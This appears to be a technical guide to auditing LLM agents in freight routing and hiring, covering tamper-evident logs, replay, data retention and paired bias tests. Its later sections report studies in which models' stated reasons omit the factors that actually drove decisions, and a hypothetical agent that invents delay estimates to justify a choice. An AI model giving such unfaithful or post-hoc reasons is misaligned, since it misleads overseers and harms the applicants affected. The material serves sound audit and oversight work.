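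| Options considered | Wait: delivery 19 March at the earliest. Road: 20 March. Rail: 16 March |
| Retries | 14:20, book train: no reply. 14:22, status check: no booking found. 14:24, second attempt. Bookings made: one |
| Approval | Planner P-07, 14:17, for this booking up to $5,200. Screen showed both quotes and all three dates |
| Override | P-07 moved collection from 06:00 to 09:00 |
| Linked decision | Cancellation of one driver's shift, in its own record |
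| Reasoning text | Supplier's summaries of three passages |
| Stated reason (claim) | "Only rail from the second port delivers by 17 March." |

The booking count comes from *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which lists an execution count among the things to log for each action. The count shows whether the retry booked a second train. The approval row includes what the planner saw, as Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend. A planner who saw only "Rail, $5,200, approve?" would have approved the price without knowing that a cheaper option existed. They also want the approval to carry a digital signature that ties the person to that particular action, since anyone with database access can type "P-07".

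Cancelling the shift was a separate decision about a person, so it gets its own record. The importer can then give the haulage platform everything about the driver without disclosing the carriers' quotes. The record would list her two refusals of weekend work among the documents the agent read, followed by the stated reason: "Container diverted. One driver fewer needed on Thursday." An auditor would immediately see that the agent had read about the refusals but left them out of its reason.

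The mismatch is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the refusals decided the matter, because an agent can read a document without using it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes what influenced an agent's decision from what supports it. In its example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. A company that saves only the evidence the agent cites will miss such influences.

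### Recording reasons and recording changes

Both records keep the stated reason as a line of free text. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes splitting it into fields for the claim, the type of claim, the premises, the evidence, the warrant (the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim), the counter-reasons, any failed checks and any missing evidence. It also sets an operating rule, "no durable state change without a TRACE record". Under that rule, the importer's software could not book a train until a record existed with a verdict on the claims behind the booking, and it would have to withhold the booking if the record were incomplete.

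Their main example is a flood rescue. A forecasting model gives a boat's northern route a 0.92 chance of success, but it also gives a low score (0.28) for how well its data support the forecast and a high score (0.82) for how unfamiliar the situation is. The record therefore marks the claim about the route as deferred and lists the missing evidence, a current view of the channel. A drone then finds debris in the channel. The software adds a revised record rejecting the northern route, keeps the old one, and adds another record approving a southern route.

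The importer could use the field for missing evidence in the same way, for example to hold a booking until the rail operator confirms its timetable. The format would help the wholesaler less. The claim would be that the applicant doesn't merit an interview, the premise that she has four years of experience, and the warrant that the job description asks for five. These fields are consistent with one another, but none includes the career break. Chang and Chang acknowledge that the checks only verify consistency, so a writer that fabricates evidence can pass all of them. The writer filling in the fields may be a language model.

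TRACE has no experimental support yet. Its designers acknowledge that the numbers in the flood example are invented, and they leave the comparison that would test TRACE's value for later work. They do list in advance the results that would count against the design. One is that an agent required to write a record before acting does no better than an identical agent without that requirement.

Neither worked record would show how the wholesaler came to use version 12 of its prompt. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of such changes. In its hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model and prompt were live that day, who approved them and whether anyone had bypassed a control. The log records technical events, such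 as an evaluation or a change of prompt, in one sequence with human decisions. The decisions include approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a control, under stated conditions) and attestations, such as a statement that the tests were complete.

The evidence for this proposal is a small open-source Python library, which shows that the trail can be built. Ojewale and colleagues expect modest overhead but report no measurements, and nobody has yet studied whether auditors find such trails useful. Nian and colleagues object that the trail follows the life of a model rather than a single run, so it has no events for delegated tasks or retries. The library's component for live systems records hashes of requests and responses instead of their full text. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. An auditor can use it to confirm that a CV she has is the one the agent read, but she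 can't recover the CV from it.

The wholesaler needs a log of changes as well as a record of each decision, with version numbers to link the two. I would leave TRACE's fields optional until someone has tested them, though a field for missing evidence takes little work to add.

### What happens when somebody changes an entry

Suppose the applicant complains, and an administrator at the wholesaler opens the log and changes "Approval: none" to "Approval: recruiter R-04". In an ordinary database table, the change may leave no sign. Nian and colleagues place such a table at level 0 on an integrity scale. Level 1 is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone delete or reorder old ones. At level 2, hashes link the entries, and at level 3, somebody signs the entries.

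A hash chain works as follows. The software computes a hash for each entry from its contents and the hash of the entry before:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. The first entry has no predecessor, so the library by Ojewale and colleagues uses the word "GENESIS" instead. Changing a single character of an entry produces a completely different hash.

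The applicant's decision is entry 217 of 400. After the administrator changes it, its contents no longer match the hash stored beside it, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. She could replace that hash too, but entry 218 depends on the old one, so the mismatch would move there. To hide the change, she has to recompute all 184 hashes from 217 to 400. The hash function isn't secret, and a computer can do this in a few milliseconds. A chain by itself therefore protects the record only from someone who can't rewrite everything after the changed entry.

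The last entry is even less protected, since no entry follows it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited single entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, the chain detected nine of the edits and missed the one at the end. It also missed every fork, in which someone keeps two internally consistent versions of the history and shows different versions to different auditors.

A digital signature makes rewriting harder. Whoever holds a private key can sign an entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the administrator doesn't have the private key, she can't produce valid signatures for her 184 new entries. But if the key is on the wholesaler's own server, the wholesaler can still rewrite its history and sign the result. The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside the company. An altered log, or a second version of it, then won't match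 the hash the outsider holds.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the hashes on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 for 100,000 events. They argue that this is worth doing when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance whom to trust, but accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits. An independent timestamping service would probably suit the wholesaler. With any of these methods, the wholesaler has to start before it makes the decisions whose records it wants to protect because, as Nian and colleagues point out, signing an old log proves nothing about what happened to it earlier.

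Checking and recording each tool call adds little delay. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes software that intercepts each call, scans it, applies the company's rules and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. The software also writes signed and chained records. Nian and colleagues, whose team includes two of the same researchers, report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 14.7 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Those figures cover the whole interception. By comparison, the model itself typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

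The chain accounts for very little of this time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds per event, using mostly synthetic data. *CascadeLedger* (2026) measured a median of 0.24 milliseconds to record a request and 0.41 milliseconds to bind hashes to it. In *AuditWeave* (2026), chained recording took 93 times as long as adding an item to a plain list, but a single processor core could still write about 44,600 events a second.

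Protecting traces against tampering adds little overhead, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues found little reporting of it in their review of 71 works on agent traces. Suppliers of agent tools may be ahead of researchers. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, a page about its own tools for agents, describes append-only, hash-chained logs of every tool call.

### Missing entries and false reasons

A chain protects only the entries that reach it. If the importer's agent has a second way to book a train, perhaps through a web browser, a booking made there never enters the log, and the log still passes every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder does not guarantee a complete log. It also cannot guarantee the truth of entries written after an attacker has taken over the computer that runs it.

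Finding missing entries requires comparing the log with another source. *Mandato* (2026) plans to count the calls that the receiving system saw and measure the share with a matching log entry, while deliberately restarting the recorder and cutting off the services it depends on. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect. This test is still only a plan, but the importer could do a rough version immediately by comparing its log with the rail operator's invoices. This is harder for the wholesaler because a rejected applicant generates no invoice, but it can at least check that all four hundred applications have a decision record.

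Integrity checks also don't show whether the agent's stated reasons are the real ones. The trace about the missing fifth year would pass them even though it omits the career break. A valid signature would show only that nobody had altered the trace since the software signed it. A personnel manager who sees "verified" beside a record may think that somebody has verified the reason, so the label should name what the software checked, for example "unaltered since 14 January". Ojewale and colleagues state the limit more generally, saying that their trails show the order of events but not that one caused another.

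### Running the decision again

To find out whether the career break mattered, the wholesaler has to run the agent again. "Replay" can mean two things here, and suppliers may use it for either.

In the first kind, software checks that the saved actions and results are consistent with each other. *CascadeLedger* does this offline in a median of 0.96 milliseconds per trace. The result is the same every time because the software uses the saved responses instead of generating new ones. It can show that the agent read version 3 of the job description, but not what the agent would have done with a different CV.

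The second kind sends the saved inputs to the model again, and the answer may differ. One cause is randomness in how the model picks tokens, most of which can be removed by setting the temperature to zero. Small differences remain on many hosted services because computers round off after each calculation, and the order of the calculations can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may change too. The supplier may also alter its software or hardware without changing the model's name.

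Good logging doesn't fix this. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports two studies of language models on shared hosted services. Both studies saved every request, response, hash, timestamp and retry, and the record showed no engineering fault, but both failed a threshold set in advance.

A single rerun therefore doesn't prove that somebody falsified the original rejection if it ends in "invite", or that the record is right if it ends in "reject". The wholesaler needs to run the agent enough times to estimate how often it rejects this CV, and to record the number of runs and their dates. It should do this soon, before the supplier retires the model.

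### When the supplier withholds the reasoning

Model suppliers differ in what they return, so the record needs to show whether the reasoning field holds the raw chain of thought, a supplier's summary, an encrypted copy or nothing. If the field is empty, the record should also include the reason, since the supplier may have returned nothing or somebody may have forgotten to request the summary.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed and what then happened, but not the model's raw reasoning. They leave the reasoning out on the grounds that its text varies between suppliers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that suppliers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

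Those are fair grounds for a recorder used to investigate deleted databases, where the main question is what the agent did, but they are weaker for hiring. Without the stated reasons, an auditor has nothing to test, and in Young's hint experiments the models acknowledged a hint about three times as often in their thinking text as in their answers. The wholesaler should save whatever reasoning its contract allows and label it as a claim. If the contract forbids this, the wholesaler can require the agent to give a short reason in a fixed field when it writes each decision. That reason is still only a claim, and it will probably reveal less than the text the wholesaler can't keep.

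A missing chain of thought does less damage than missing inputs, because the wholesaler can still use the inputs to test the effect of the career break.

### How much to keep about each person

The most useful record for an auditor contains the applicant's entire CV and perhaps a model's speculation about her, but the GDPR limits how long companies may keep personal data. Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to minimise personal content and prefer metadata to raw text. For a hiring agent, this advice goes too far if it means discarding the CV, because nobody can rerun a decision from metadata alone. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with data minimisation but don't offer a way to reconcile the two.

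Removing an entry from an append-only log breaks the chain, so companies usually keep personal content out of the log. They encrypt the CV and the reasoning, store them elsewhere and put only their hashes in the chain. When the retention period ends, they can delete the files or destroy the decryption key, and the chain will still pass its checks.

In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each event has its own key, which the software derives from a master key for the whole batch. Destroying the key to an applicant's record achieves nothing if the company can derive it again, so the company must also destroy the master key, after re-encrypting anything else in the batch that it still needs. It is uncertain whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily somebody could link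 the remaining metadata to a person. A log that still contains "application 217, rejected, 14 January" may be easy to link to the applicant.

Separate keys also limit what an auditor sees. A company can hand over the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can check that those three are genuine without reading the rest. The importer could disclose the record of the driver's shift this way. It could also delete that record before the container's customs documents, which it has to keep for years. The company should also keep a separate log of access to the records, as Ojewale and colleagues recommend, so that a recruiter can't browse old applicants' files without leaving a trace.

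Bias tests create a harder conflict, because they require information that a careful employer would prefer not to hold. To find out whether the agent invites fewer women than men with similar experience, the wholesaler has to know which applicants are women. Sex and age are ordinary personal data under the GDPR, but ethnicity and health are special categories of data, which companies generally may not process without a specific legal ground. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

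An employer can instead test the agent on invented CVs that differ only in, say, the applicant's first name. This requires no data about real people and can show whether the agent reacts to the name, but not whether a penalty for career breaks falls mainly on women among the people who actually apply. Guessing applicants' sex or ethnicity from their names avoids asking them, but it leaves the employer holding sensitive information, some of which will be wrong.

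I think an employer that screens applicants on this scale would do better to ask them for the information voluntarily and store it apart from the decision records. Neither the agent nor the recruiters should have access to it. A few testers can link the answers to the decision records through a random identifier, report results by group and delete the individual answers on a fixed date. Some applicants will decline, perhaps more often in the groups with the most reason to worry, so the results will have gaps. An employer that hires three people a year would learn almost nothing from such small groups and should test with invented CVs instead.

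## Testing a hiring agent's stated reasons against its decisions

The wholesaler has the agent's inputs, prompt and model version on file, so it can test whether career breaks lower applicants' chances in general, and whether this effect appears in the agent's traces. The test requires many pairs of applications that differ in a single feature. Economists have used the same method on human recruiters for decades, sending employers matched CVs under different names.

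### The paired test

The wholesaler first lists the features it wants to vary. It can take some from discrimination law, such as signs of an applicant's sex, race or age. It can find others by reading a sample of CVs and asking what a careless recruiter might react to, such as a career break, a foreign degree or a distant address. It should also include a few features that ought to matter, such as years of inventory work, because an agent that ignores those can't screen applicants properly. Suppose the list has 20 features.

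To test career breaks, the wholesaler writes 1,000 realistic CVs in two versions, one with a two-year break and one without, and keeps everything else as similar as it can. It runs both versions through the agent with the same prompt, job description, model version and settings it uses for real applicants. Each version gets a fresh session, so the agent can't compare the two. The results might look like this.

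| | No break: invite | No break: reject |
|---|---|---|
| Break: invite | 210 | 30 |
| Break: reject | 60 | 700 |

In 910 pairs, the agent made the same decision on both versions, so these pairs provide no evidence that the break mattered. In the other 90, called discordant pairs, the decision changed. Some decisions would change by chance even if the break had no effect, but those changes should favour each version about equally often. The agent rejected only the version with the break in 60 pairs and only the version without it in 30. Overall, it invited 27% of applicants without the break and 24% with it, an effect of 3 percentage points.

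McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how lopsided the split is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

Here b and c are the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction. If the break had no systematic effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.16% of the time (p ≈ 0.0016). Some versions of the test subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.34 and p ≈ 0.0022.

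Researchers often accept a result when p is below 0.05, but that threshold is too lenient when testing 20 features. Even if none of them had any effect, there would be roughly a 64% chance that at least one test passed. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0025, and the career break still passes.

The wholesaler then reads the 180 traces from the 90 discordant pairs and counts the pairs in which at least one trace gives the career break as a reason. It finds 5 (5.6%), so the agent penalises career breaks but rarely includes them in its stated reasons.

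Chance probably caused many of the 90 flips, and the traces in those pairs had no effect of the break to report, so the other 85 pairs may not all hide the real reason. If chance caused 30 flips in each direction, the break was responsible for only 30 of the 90, and an agent that disclosed the break every time it mattered might score 33%. The wholesaler can estimate how many flips come from chance by running identical CVs twice and counting how often the decision changes.

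### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this kind of test on real résumés from information technology workers, changing names and pronouns to suggest that the applicant was Black or White, male or female.

The researchers began with a simple prompt that told the models not to discriminate, and four open-weight models showed racial gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a culture description from the company's careers page. In some tests they also told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, even though the prompt still included the instruction not to discriminate.

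Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of its culture caused this, so they removed that language. The gaps stayed about the same size.

The answer format also affected the racial gaps. When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer only yes or no, Meta's description produced gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote a short chain of thought first, but came back when the prompt also required the top 10%. An employer therefore can't rely on a supplier's bias test that used a different prompt. It has to test the prompt it uses, including the paragraph about company values.

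In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet invited Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks then examined its traces from that setting for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. They found no mention of race or gender in any of the traces.

One of the pairs shows how little a reader could learn from the traces, since a recruiter who read only one of them would find it sensible. The model invited "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé. In both traces, it praised the long experience, the engineering degree and the leadership roles, and criticized the résumé's format and the applicant's government background. But it decided that Williams's skills were transferable, while Baker's background might keep him out of the top tier.

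Some of the 63 flips may have happened by chance, and a sample of that size can't rule out a true mention rate of up to about 5%. But the researchers searched for any mention of race or gender, which is a much easier standard to meet than citing either as a reason. The search found no mentions, so this result doesn't depend on how strictly someone reads the text, as the low rates in hint tests partly do.

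### Searching for factors nobody thought of

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated pipeline that also chooses which features to test. The paper defines more formally what the pipeline is meant to find.

For a factor c and an application x, the pipeline writes a version x⁺ that adds or strengthens the factor and a version x⁻ that weakens or removes it. The model's decision M is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The discordant pairs form two sets:

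D⁺ = {x : M(x⁺) = 1 and M(x⁻) = 0}

D⁻ = {x : M(x⁺) = 0 and M(x⁻) = 1}

The factor is an "unverbalized bias" if the sizes of D⁺ and D⁻ differ significantly on McNemar's test and the model cites the factor as a justification in no more than 30% of the discordant pairs. The wholesaler's career break would qualify, with 30 pairs in D⁺, 60 in D⁻ and a citation rate of 5.6%. "Bias" here means a systematic shift in decisions, whether or not the shift is justified.

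Under the definition, a model has cited a factor even if it mentions the factor only to dismiss it, which is awkward for auditors. Suppose the wholesaler's agent writes that a career break is "not a concern" but rejects the applicant because of it. The pipeline would treat the break as disclosed, although the trace is false and does more harm than one that leaves the break out.

The search starts by sorting the applications into 10 clusters of similar ones and taking three from each. Without seeing any decisions, a language model reads these 30 applications and generates a list of factors that might sway a biased reader, with ways to add and remove each one. For hiring, it generated 260 factors. The software dropped 3 as duplicates and 167 because their edits were poor, often changing something besides the intended factor. That left 90 to test on up to 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job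 description.

To save money, the pipeline tests a small sample first and doubles it at each stage. It drops a factor once the model has cited it too often or once a significant result has become very unlikely. It can also stop early when the evidence for an effect is strong, but the threshold is much stricter at the early stages because repeated checking makes a false positive more likely.

The researchers ran the search on seven models from 2025: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. In hiring, five of the seven favoured women and five favoured applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black, without citing gender or race as a reason. QwQ-32B also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, though the job description didn't ask for it. The effects ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points.

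The published hiring results cover 13 versions of these factors on seven models, or 91 combinations. The search found an uncited effect in 23 of them and excluded another 23 because the model cited the factor. In the other 45, the effect wasn't significant or the pipeline hadn't tested that version of the factor on that model. The table's caption describes the 23 excluded combinations as significant effects, but according to an appendix, some of them involve factors the pipeline dropped before testing whether they changed any decisions. The results for those untested combinations show that the model often gave the factor as a reason, but not whether the factor affected its decisions.

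For each of the six models with a detailed breakdown, the pipeline dropped between 47 and 65 of the 90 hiring factors because the model cited them as reasons often enough. Some of these factors had large effects. An address in the job's city instead of a distant country raised the invitation rate by 20 points, and the model cited location in every response checked. Good English raised the rate by 21.5 points and appeared as a reason in 79% of the reasoning. A trace may therefore be a fair guide to the main factors but omit a smaller one, such as a 3-point preference for one sex.

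Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to fix this. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct start from the same base model, but only QwQ was trained specifically for reasoning. On loan applications, each cited about 97% of the factors that had a significant effect and omitted three. This is only one pair of models on one task, but it suggests that a reasoning model's better record on some hint tests may not carry over to ordinary applications.

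The pipeline looks for hidden factors, but a factor can be unlawful without being hidden. Grok 4.1 Fast had few uncited effects, partly because it discussed demographics openly. On university applications, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses for one factor, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes argued that an applicant would add diversity. An agent that cites an applicant's race as a reason passes the test for hidden factors but may still expose the company using it to a lawsuit, so the wholesaler should also read the list of cited factors.

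An agent can get a clean result and still have hidden factors. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour certain loan applicants, the pipeline caught 85% of the planted preferences. It correctly excluded every preference that the model was told to state openly. It missed the other 15% because the software that reads the traces misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the factor.

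### Which groups the models favour

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that only the oldest of the 14 models it tested copied the prejudices of human recruiters. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level job postings. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans.

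GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on gender. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten others favoured women, and two showed no clear preference.

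| Model | Race: group favoured | Gender: group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White, 2.12 points | Men, 1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women, 5.80 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 points | Women, 2.12 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black, 0.67 points | Women, 0.18 points* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black, 0.37 points* | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

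\* Not significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations, possibly caused by changes in how developers train models to behave. They may be right, but their older generation is a single model. The researchers also required one-word answers and switched off reasoning where they could, so there are no traces to compare with the decisions. An agent that writes before it decides could behave differently, as Karvonen and Marks found.

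The wording of a job advertisement can also affect a model's ratings. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate whose profile stated their gender or race. On average, women scored higher than men for jobs advertised in cooperative language (7.53 against 7.11), but slightly lower for jobs advertised with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" (6.72 against 6.85). The two groups of jobs also had different titles, but women's scores still fell when the models were given only the descriptions.

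For race, the same researchers compared advertisements that welcomed under-represented groups with ones that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". Black candidates' average score fell furthest, from 8.45 under the first kind to 6.25 under the second, while White candidates' average fell from 7.16 to 6.16. The second kind of wording therefore nearly removed an advantage that Black candidates had under the first. The researchers report that it penalised candidates who weren't White, but this is less accurate because White candidates had the lowest average under both kinds of advertisement.

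An earlier audit found no consistent direction of bias. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) submitted three fictitious résumés, in 13 variants, to eight consumer chatbots and asked for a score out of 100. On a résumé for a human resources job, the fast version of Mistral's chatbot scored White men 6.3 points lower than an identical résumé with no name. The fast version of Google's Gemini lowered its scores for all six combinations of race and gender on a weak résumé. The presence of a name seemed to affect Gemini's scores more than the particular group did.

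Based on these audits, an employer cannot safely assume which group its agent favours. Most of the recent gaps favour women and Black applicants, which is still unequal treatment. A bias test should therefore look for gaps in both directions.

### Comparing outcomes without reading anything

An employer can also check its agent's results without any traces or invented CVs. Suppose that over a year the agent screens 200 men and 200 women for similar posts, and invites 60 of the men (30%) and 45 of the women (22.5%). The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one:

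22.5% / 30% = 0.75

A long-standing US guideline treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that the employer may have to justify. Bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144 also report impact ratios, though the law sets no passing score.

The guideline is crude because the ratio doesn't account for sample size. With 200 people in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. With 400 in each group and the same rates, that falls to about 1.6%, but the ratio is 0.75 in both cases. The ratio also depends on how selective the agent is. The 3-point penalty for career breaks reduces the invitation rate from 27% to 24%, a ratio of 0.89. The same 3-point drop from 10% to 7% would give a ratio of 0.70.

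Real hiring systems can score well on this measure. Webster cites a study of a commercial platform that assessed about 400,000 candidates, with ratios of 0.93 for Black compared with White candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men. People affiliated with the platform wrote the study, so someone independent should check those figures.

An outcome audit has a large advantage over a test with changed names because it covers every way the agent might disadvantage a group, such as a penalty for career breaks. But it can't identify the cause of a disparity. Women in the sample may have had less relevant experience on average, or applied for posts with more competition.

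Combining the two kinds of test shows how much of the gap in invitation rates the agent's treatment of career breaks explains. Suppose 40% of the women and 10% of the men had a career break. A 3-point penalty would then reduce the women's invitation rate by 1.2 points and the men's by 0.3, which would explain 0.9 points of the gap. The total gap is 7.5 points, so correcting the penalty wouldn't close it, and the wholesaler would have to look for other causes.

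### Ways to get a misleading result

Language models often write the paired CVs, and some of their edits are strange. One edit in *Biases in the Blind Spot* changes a job title to "male Director of Information Technology". Another adds membership of a historically Black fraternity, which signals race but also gives the applicant an extra activity. If the agent reacts to the odd wording or the extra activity, the test will record that reaction as a preference about gender or race.

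Removing a career break means either adding experience or changing dates, so the wholesaler could make two sets of pairs, one for each method. If the agent favours the version without a break in both sets, the break explains the preference better than experience or dates do. If it favours that version only when the edit adds experience, it may just be rewarding experience.

Names cause a similar problem because they suggest more than race or sex. Webster points out that they can also suggest social class, region and when a family immigrated. A test that uses one name for each group could be measuring the reputation of that name, so the wholesaler should use several names for each group.

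Removing names from résumés doesn't remove other clues to an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks took the names off résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models tended to favour applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signals for race, which supports their view that race was involved.

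The researchers compared Spanish with other languages to examine the models' preference for it. Adding Spanish to a CV raised invitation rates by 3.5 to 5 percentage points on four models, while French and German made almost no difference and Mandarin helped on one model. This suggests that the models were reacting partly to an association with Hispanic applicants and not just to a useful skill, though the samples were small and the researchers warn against relying on the figures.

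An agent can also look fair because it is bad at screening. The fast version of Grok gave Webster's finance and human resources résumés the same scores whatever name was on them. But for a human resources job, it gave 92 to both a candidate whose career was in human resources and a banking team manager with a degree in graphic design. ChatGPT's fast version gave them 83 and 61. If the wholesaler's agent shows no bias, the wholesaler should also check that it gives low scores to plainly unsuitable résumés.

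The automated search improves on a list written by hand, but it covers only the features a language model suggests, so it can miss others that affect decisions. Its results also vary between runs. When the researchers repeated the search five times with one model on loan applications, they found a gender effect every time and an effect of English proficiency four times. Someone who knows the job should add to the list. A warehouse manager, for instance, might add forklift certificates from abroad.

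A test on a small sample is likely to miss a small effect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* calculates the smallest effect that a test would detect 80% of the time, assuming the decision changes in one pair out of five. At about the threshold the wholesaler uses, that effect is between 8 and 9 points with 400 pairs and between 4 and 5 with 1,600. If the wholesaler tested only its 400 applications, it would probably miss a 3-point penalty and might report that its agent treats career breaks fairly.

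Running the agent several times on each CV reduces the effect of random variation between runs, but the test still needs many different CVs. Fifty runs on one CV give a precise estimate of how the agent treats that CV, but the result may not apply to others.

The results also go out of date as models change. The three OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested in sequence favoured White-sounding names in 2023, Black-sounding names in 2024 and neither in 2026. Two versions from one supplier can also differ widely on the same day, as when Gemini's slow version scored Webster's weakest résumé nearly 30 points lower than its fast version did. The wholesaler should repeat its tests whenever the model, the prompt or the job description changes, and record the version numbers with each set of results.

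### Why the agent rejected one applicant

Suppose an applicant with a career break complains, and the wholesaler has only its test of 1,000 pairs. The agent rejected 760 of the versions with a break, and for 700 of those applicants it also rejected the version without one. The decision changed for the other 60, about 8% of the 760, and chance may account for half of those changes. The test shows that the agent penalises career breaks, but it suggests that the break probably wasn't decisive for a typical rejected applicant who had one.

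The inventory analyst in the earlier example isn't typical. When the wholesaler ran the analyst's CV repeatedly, the agent rejected it in 18 of 20 runs with the break and 3 of 20 without it. This is strong evidence that the break counted heavily against her, even though the average penalty is only 3 points. Her other qualifications may have put her close to the cutoff for an invitation, where a small penalty matters most. Someone with no inventory experience would be rejected with or without the break.

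An average effect of zero doesn't rule out an effect in a particular case, because effects on different people can cancel out. An agent might count a break against applicants for senior posts but in favour of applicants for junior ones. If 45 decisions flipped in each direction, McNemar's statistic would be 0, and the wholesaler would see the pattern only if it analysed the two kinds of post separately.

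For the same reason, a trace that mentions the break doesn't show whether the break affected the decision in that case, and a group-level citation rate of 5.6% doesn't prove that a particular trace left anything out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* recommends treating a factor the pipeline finds as a candidate for further audit, not as a finding of discrimination. For the applicant who complained, that audit means rerunning her own application with and without the break.

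## Checking a routing agent's reasons against costs and constraints

Most routing decisions depend on prices, dates and capacities, so an auditor can check the agent's reasons by calculation. The importer's agent gave this reason for diverting the container: "Only rail from the second port delivers by 17 March." An auditor can check that against the delivery dates in the decision record. The wholesaler, by contrast, has to rerun its agent to find out why it rejected an applicant, because no formula gives the right answer for a CV.

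The calculation shows whether the agent chose well given the figures it had, but not whether it chose for that reason or whether the figures were right.

### Where the delay estimate came from

Suppose the importer has to send a load of valves to a customer by one of two routes. Route A costs €4,200 and has a 0.30 chance of delay. Route B costs €4,900 and has a 0.10 chance. Late delivery costs €3,000. The expected cost of each route is its price plus the chance of delay times the cost of lateness:

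A: 4,200 + 0.30 × 3,000 = 5,100

B: 4,900 + 0.10 × 3,000 = 5,200

The agent books A and writes that it has the lower expected cost. The arithmetic is correct, but the difference is only €100, and A would no longer be the cheaper option if its chance of delay exceeded one third or if lateness cost more than €3,500. The auditor can find the prices in the carriers' quotes and the cost of lateness in the sales contract, but the source of A's 0.30 chance of delay is harder to establish.

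The agent may have looked up the carrier's history and found that 12 of its last 40 loads on this route were late. The log would then contain the query and its result. But 40 loads are too few to tell a delay rate of 0.30 from one third, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 44%. The importer would need roughly 730 loads. A more accurate reason would be that the routes cost about the same and A looks slightly cheaper. Choosing A by mistake wouldn't cost much, since even if its true chance of delay is 0.40, it costs only €200 more than B on average.

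If the log contains no source for the 0.30, the model may have produced a number to suit a choice it had already made. The importer can test this by changing the cost of lateness, which does not affect whether a truck is late. At €4,000, A is cheaper only if its chance of delay is below 0.275. If the agent now tends to write 0.25 and book A again, it is adjusting its estimates to fit its choices.

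### Letting a solver make the choice

In the valves example, the agent picks the route itself. The importer could instead have the agent supply the inputs, such as delay estimates and deadlines, and let a solver find the cheapest plan that fits them.

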